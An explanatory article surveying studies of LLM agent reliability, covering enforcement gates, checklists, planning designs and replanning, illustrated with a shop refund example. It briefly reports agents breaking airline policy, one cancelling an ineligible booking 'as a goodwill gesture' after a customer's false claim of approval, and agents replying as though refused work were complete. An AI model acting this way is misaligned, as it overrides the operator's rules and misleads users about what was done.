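Under the second scoring, the gate's lead over the instruction is no longer significant, and neither is the instruction's lead over the checklist. The checklist provides the largest single gain. The paper's conclusion that showing the record to an agent is unreliable therefore depends partly on the scoring, at least for this model. On fifteen-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B still did much better with the gate (97%) than with the instruction (77%).

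A version with real tool calls largely avoids the problem, because mentioning a step doesn't run a tool. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 ten-step episodes per cell, without reasoning.

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 34% | 52% |
| Checklist | 62% | 58% |
| Instruction | 96% | 88% |
| Gate | 98% | 88% |
| Gate that also refuses steps the user didn't request | 98% | 96% |

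The gate never had to refuse a call from Qwen3-235B. It refused 63 calls from Qwen3.6-35B, but the success rate didn't rise. When the user asked for a blocked step, this agent often completed the missing prerequisites itself and then took the step, so each call was allowed when it was made. The test counts that as an error because the user wanted to approve every step. The shop, however, would want this behavior, so that the agent looks up Maria's account before a refund without being asked.

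### The gate still needs an obedient agent

Zhang and colleagues write that "enforcement needs no obedience". A gate can block forbidden steps whether or not the agent follows instructions, but the agent must still carry out the permitted steps to complete an episode. Except in the airline test described below, the gate was always tested together with the instructions, so those results don't show what a gate would achieve alone.

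In one of their controls, moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt lowered the gate's success rate from 98% to 66% for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, and from 97% to 26% for Qwen3.6-35B on fifteen-step projects. The gate still blocked forbidden steps, but the agents left out required ones. A developer who adds a gate should therefore also test where to put the message that tells the agent what to do next.

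### A record the agent writes itself

In another version, the agent kept its own list of finished and cancelled steps, and the program showed the list back to the agent without checking it. Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 70% of ten-step episodes with its own list and 55% with the accurate checklist. In fifteen-step episodes, the rates were 79% and 59%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status down commits the agent to it more strongly than reading one does.

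If refusals don't count as actions, the agent's own list loses most of its advantage over the checklist, scoring 81% and 80% against 79% and 77%. The list also didn't stop the agent from repeating steps. In 24 of 26 repeats in the ten-step episodes, the list already showed the step as done.

Memory systems, which search past conversations for relevant passages, worked poorly as a replacement for the transcript. Agents that saw only the prompt, the last two exchanges and the search results succeeded in at most 2 of 128 episodes. But adding similar past exchanges to the full transcript raised the ten-step rate from 38% to 67%. The search often placed the agent's original receipt next to the new request, which fits the finding that agents rely on their own receipts.

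### What one added sentence did

The best result for prompting comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study. The original project prompt didn't say that each step should happen only once. With reasoning enabled and only the transcript to work from, DeepSeek succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence saying that each step "is performed ONCE", and another telling the agent to confirm a finished step unless the user explicitly orders a redo. When DeepSeek ran the same episodes with the new prompt, it succeeded in all 32.

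The addition gives the prompt a rule it had lacked. Without that rule, the agent could reasonably treat a new work order as a new order, so the earlier failures weren't clearly disobedience. The capitals in "ONCE" may have had no effect.

Without reasoning, the same text helped less. DeepSeek went from 4 successes to 11, repeating far fewer steps but still leaving out required ones. Qwen3-235B went from 30% to 38% on ten-step episodes. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B rose from 29% to 80%, although the researchers had also rearranged the traps between those two rounds. A developer should write the missing rule before building a gate, but may still need the gate for a weaker agent. Even 32 successes out of 32 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%, and the researchers didn't test DeepSeek with both the gate and the new text.

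### When the program misreads the request

The instruction and gate versions depend on the matcher. In the main test, the requests used standard phrases, and the matcher almost always picked the right step. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword the requests and ran 64 fifteen-step episodes with Qwen3-235B.

| Version | Standard requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
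| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction | 92% | 58% |
| Gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher misidentified only 29 of 1,216 requests in the gate version. Almost all the mistakes in the two versions came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it matched to a different equipment step. The program then reported that step as done or blocked, the agent acted on the report, and a required step never happened. With the transcript alone, the agent interpreted the same phrase correctly. The gate version still scored highest, but the test shows that a small matching error can make a task fail when the agent follows the program's output. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the user which step the program has identified, and asking the user when it can't identify one.

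Errors in the record itself do similar damage. Deliberately corrupting the record lowered the gate's success rate from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41% with 1.9. In 12 episodes, the only error was a step falsely marked as done, and all 12 failed.

A correct refusal can also mislead the user. Originally, the agent received the gate's refusal only on the next turn, after the user had seen its reply. With Qwen3.6-35B, the reply read as though the work was complete in 70 of 86 refused steps. In the shop, Maria might read that her refund was on its way after the gate had blocked it. When the agent received the refusal before replying, there were no such replies in 89 refusals, and the success rate did not fall.

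### Airline rules and a simulated week

Two outside benchmarks gave opposite results. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, Zhang and colleagues compiled the airline's policy into rules and checked every proposed booking change against them. Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice in each version, always with the full policy in its prompt.

| Version | Tasks passed | Changes that broke a rule |
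|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown with tool results | 52% | 4 |
| First attempt stopped with a warning, repeat allowed | 49% | 8 |
| Forbidden changes refused | 54% | 0 |

The gate's gain of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval from 4 to 26, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The three stronger versions passed too similar a number of tasks for the study to distinguish them on that measure, but they differ more clearly in how many forbidden changes got through.

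Agents repeated the call after 9 of the 30 warnings, and 8 of those repeats still broke a rule. In one case, a simulated customer claimed that a colleague had already approved a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't qualify and cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture". A warning that lets the agent immediately repeat the call is therefore a poor choice for a rule that customers have reason to dispute.

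The same gate made little difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of that agent's runs contained a change the gate could have stopped. Most of the agent's errors were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight.

PM-Bench, the other benchmark, tests whether an agent remembers to act at the right moment during a simulated week. Some tasks become due when an event appears in the text, and others depend on a clock or other reading that the agent has to request. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed tasks and tasks done when they weren't due.

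| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own list | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate on tasks the matcher considers not due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate on finished or cancelled tasks only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The checklist did best or tied for best with both models, and it beat the agent's own list. The smaller model scored lower when a gate enforced the matcher's judgement than it did with the transcript. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due. Each score is an average of four runs through the same simulated week, so the ranking could differ in other scenarios.

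For the shop, a gate on `issue_refund` needs only a fact from the program's log. To force a lookup only for messages about an order, the program would have to classify what each customer wants. If it misclassified Maria's message as a question about opening hours, it would leave the lookup to the agent, even though the rule was meant to cover messages like hers.

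## Does a mandatory plan or a separate planning agent make workflows more reliable?

A plan makes an agent more reliable mainly when code carries it out. Agents that only read a plan often depart from it, even if the same model wrote it. In the closest comparison, they completed about as many tasks as agents without a plan. Code keeps to the plan even when the plan is bad.

### Four planning designs

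Suppose the right plan for Maria's message is to look up her account, compare her payments and then reply. The shop could obtain and use a plan in four ways:

1. The prompt asks the agent to write a plan before it acts. The agent may skip this.
2. The program forces a first call to a planning tool, such as `write_plan`, which only saves the text. On models that accept forced calls, the agent is certain to write something.
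3. A planning agent writes the plan, and a second agent reads it. The second agent still chooses each of its own calls.
4. A planning agent writes the plan as a list of tool calls, and code runs them in order.

With any of the first three, the agent can have "look up the account first" in its context and still call `send_reply` to promise Maria $48. Only the fourth binds later actions, because no model chooses again between steps. But the code enforces the plan rather than the shop's rule, so it skips the lookup if the plan omits it. The shop can have the program reject any plan that doesn't begin with `look_up_account`, which is simple to check when the plan is a list of calls and much harder when it is prose.

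Plan-and-Solve prompting (2023) had models write a plan before working on a problem. ReWOO (2023) planned every action in advance, which *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls "an extreme stance". In Magentic-One, a 2024 system from Microsoft, a lead agent kept a written ledger of the plan and progress. The usual alternative is ReAct (2023), in which the model reasons, makes a call and reads the result before choosing the next call.

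### The same models with a plan to read or a plan to run

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) compared agents with no plan, agents that received a plan as text, and agents whose plan was run by code. It used three models and kept the tools and action limit the same. In each case, one model both planned and acted, so the results don't show whether a stronger planner would help a weaker agent.

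Code ran the plans in four ways. The first followed a fixed plan. The second let the model revise the remaining steps after each result. In the third, one model call divided the task into subgoals and handed them to other calls. The fourth tried up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and a model picked the best outcome.

The table shows the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed. The tasks were household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), and two sets of website tasks.

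| Version | Household | Software | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% | 5.8% |
| Plan as text | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 3.8% |
| Fixed plan, run by code | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 4.8% |
| Revisable plan, run by code | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 5.3% |
| Subgoals, run by code | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% |
| Several plans, best one kept | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 5.7% |

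The text plan raised the success rate in six of the twelve pairings of a model with a benchmark and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 5 percentage points. Running a fixed plan in code did better than the text plan in nine pairings, worse in two and the same in one. The largest gain was on household tasks, where Gemma-4-26B's success rate rose from 15.3% to 51.5%. But on WebArena, DeepSeek did 10 points worse with a fixed plan than with the text plan.

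The paper's headline result, a rise from 48% to 92%, comes from trying several plans. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, because trying several plans still beat an agent that had no plan but got three attempts and the same judge, by 12 to 38 points on household tasks and 15 to 23 on WebArena. The shop couldn't use this method, because it can't start over after refunding Maria. It could use subgoals, which worked best on software repair for all three models, though they generally took more tokens than a simple plan.

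The program also set tool choice to `required` in the agents' first turns, so that they would act instead of only writing. It did this with and without a plan, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of forcing, but it shows that an agent can make forced calls and still abandon its plan.

### How closely agents follow their own plans

Oota and colleagues used a program to match planned steps to actions in the text-plan runs. They counted a run as following its plan if it contained every planned step in order, even if it also included other actions. Depending on the model, agents followed their plans in 12% to 25% of software runs, 22% to 27% of household runs, 28% to 45% of Mind2Web runs and 42% to 68% of WebArena runs.

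The models followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, DeepSeek followed 36.7% of plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. If it followed each step 80% of the time, the expected rates would be similar, at about 37% (0.8^4.5) and 23% (0.8^6.5). The other two models' rates fell more sharply, from 36.5% to 9.5% and from 49.6% to 4.8%. These models may lose track of long plans, or longer plans may be for harder tasks.

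These percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. The program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's judgments matched each other.

An agent can also follow a poor plan perfectly. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores plan quality and plan adherence separately, using language models as judges. (GPA stands for goal, plan and action.) The judges found 95% of the errors that people had marked in a set of runs. That figure measures how well the judges detect errors, not how often agents follow their plans.

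Oota and colleagues rated plan quality on a similar scale, from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's text plans for household tasks scored 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. When the agent tried several plans, the plans scored lower, at 2.53, but it completed about 91% of the tasks. Within each version, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.18. So a developer who reads a sensible plan for Maria's case can infer little about whether the agent will handle it correctly.

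### Plans and procedures supplied by people

A plan that people write can add something the model wouldn't have thought of or done. Liu and colleagues studied coding agents whose prompt gave them a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. They recorded 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the prompt. Their compliance score combines three fractions:

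```
coverage = planned steps taken / planned steps
order    = planned steps in the right relative order / planned steps
focus    = planned steps / (planned steps + other kinds of step taken)

score    = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)
```

An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for focus. Its overall score is 0.63, which suggests moderate compliance even though the agent did no testing.

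All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed the same steps without being told. It was much larger for DeepSeek-R1, although that model had followed the plan less closely than the others. All four succeeded more often when the plan was repeated every five steps, so a reminder is an easy thing to try before building a planner.

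Some changes to the plan did more harm than deleting it. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none, but their evidence is mixed. When they removed the bug-reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 tasks, which is a different problem from planning badly. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse when they removed the final check.

A mandatory step can also cause failures. Each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs without the plan that it failed to fix in all three runs with it. In these cases, the agent wrote the test that the plan required, but the test was faulty, and the agent kept changing its fix to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the correct fixes in training, so skipping the test might not work on new bugs.

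*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) puts the procedure in code. The program keeps a list of subtasks, gives the agent one at a time, and moves on only when another model call judges the current subtask complete. With procedures written by hand, models with 20 or 70 billion parameters could outperform a 120-billion-parameter model without a procedure. Procedures written by language models also helped, but less.

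Their argument for splitting up a task is that the agent has less to consider at each step. The split raises the success rate only if

```
P(whole task in one go) < P(subtask 1) × P(subtask 2) × ... × P(subtask n)
```

If a task is split into four subtasks that each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all four succeed about 81% of the time. An agent that already completes 90% of whole tasks would do worse with this split. Because a model checks whether each subtask is complete, it could also mark a lookup as complete when it found the wrong person named Maria.

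### The "think" tool and reasoning models

A planning tool that only saves text resembles the one in Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025). The model calls that tool with a thought, and the program logs it. Willison, in a post with the same title, says the tool "does nothing at all", whereas most tools run some code.

Anthropic tested its "think" tool in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau-bench. In the airline tasks, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the model had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. With the tool but not the examples, the model did clearly worse than with both, and about as well as with its built-in extended thinking. Anthropic didn't test the examples without the tool, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tool. In the retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%.

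Anthropic changed its advice in December 2025, adding a note that recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases. Docker's *Think Tool* documentation page also calls such a tool unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning. Forcing a planning call could even be counterproductive on the Claude models that still accept forced calls, because the model skips the thinking it would otherwise do before writing the plan.

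### Planning everything at once

A full plan can save money as well as keep an agent on course. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) varied only how far ahead the agent planned. In one version, the model chose one tool call at a time. In the other, it wrote all the calls in advance, using placeholders such as `$0` for the first call's result, and replanned only if a call failed. Four models answered about 3,000 questions that required searching databases or Wikipedia.

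Accuracy differed by less than 4 points between using full plans and working one step at a time in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In two of the exceptions, Gemini-3-Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with full plans. When it worked one step at a time, it repeated a call with identical arguments on 29% and 36% of the questions in those two sets, compared with less than 2% with full plans. In the third exception, Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher working one step at a time.

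Working one step at a time used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as planning in full, because every request repeats the tool definitions and the history. The difference was largest where the agent had 27 tools, so an agent with three would save less by planning in full. Full plans usually required more output tokens, but GPT-5-mini wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as many when working one step at a time, because it reasoned again before each step.

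These questions are well suited to planning in advance. The tools only read data, so a mistaken call does no damage, and a failed call is easy to recognize because it returns no valid result.

### When the plan goes out of date

In the shop, a plan can fail without any call failing. A planner that has read only Maria's message might believe her and write

```
$0 = look_up_account(Maria's email address)
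$1 = issue_refund($0.account, 48)
$2 = send_reply("We have refunded your second payment.")
```

The lookup runs first and succeeds. The record shows a single payment, but no model reads it before the code issues the refund. Replanning after failed calls wouldn't help, since none of them fails. An agent that chose one call at a time would at least have the record before deciding on a refund.

The planners' reply is to replan more often, for instance after every result. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe when this is worth doing:

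```
replan if   value of new plan − value of old plan
            >  cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability
```

An agent that constantly changes its plan may switch back and forth between plans, a problem called instability. But a plan becomes less useful as the situation changes, so there is more reason to replan as time passes and after something unexpected happens.

In tests with Llama-3.3-70B on a survival game and a maze-like search task, planning at intervals worked better than planning before every action or never planning. In the search task, the agent that planned before every action retraced its steps most often. When told to plan "only when necessary", models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better than this instruction, and a trained model with 8 billion parameters slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion model in the survival game, 0.387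 to 0.379, while generating 85% fewer tokens. The games paused while the agent planned, so the delay did no harm, but Maria would notice it.

Oota and colleagues' results also suggest that replanning does not always help. The revisable plan did better than the fixed one in seven of the twelve pairings and worse in five. DeepSeek did better with the revisable plan on all four benchmarks, while Qwen3.6-35B did better with it only on household tasks.

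Using a separate planning agent can also cause details to get lost between the two agents. If a customer mentions two possible email addresses, the planner might reduce this to "look up the customer's account". An agent that receives only the plan wouldn't know there was a second address to try. Passing on the original message avoids this, but means sending it twice. Oota and colleagues call the handover an important source of failure, but they measured departures from the plan, not lost details.

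Replanning also weakens the guarantee that made code-run plans attractive. If the model can rewrite the remaining steps, it may remove one that the rules require, so the program would have to check each new plan as well as the first. For the shop, it is simpler to keep the lookup out of the plan. The program gets Maria's record first and then asks for a plan, which the model can base on the one payment she actually made.
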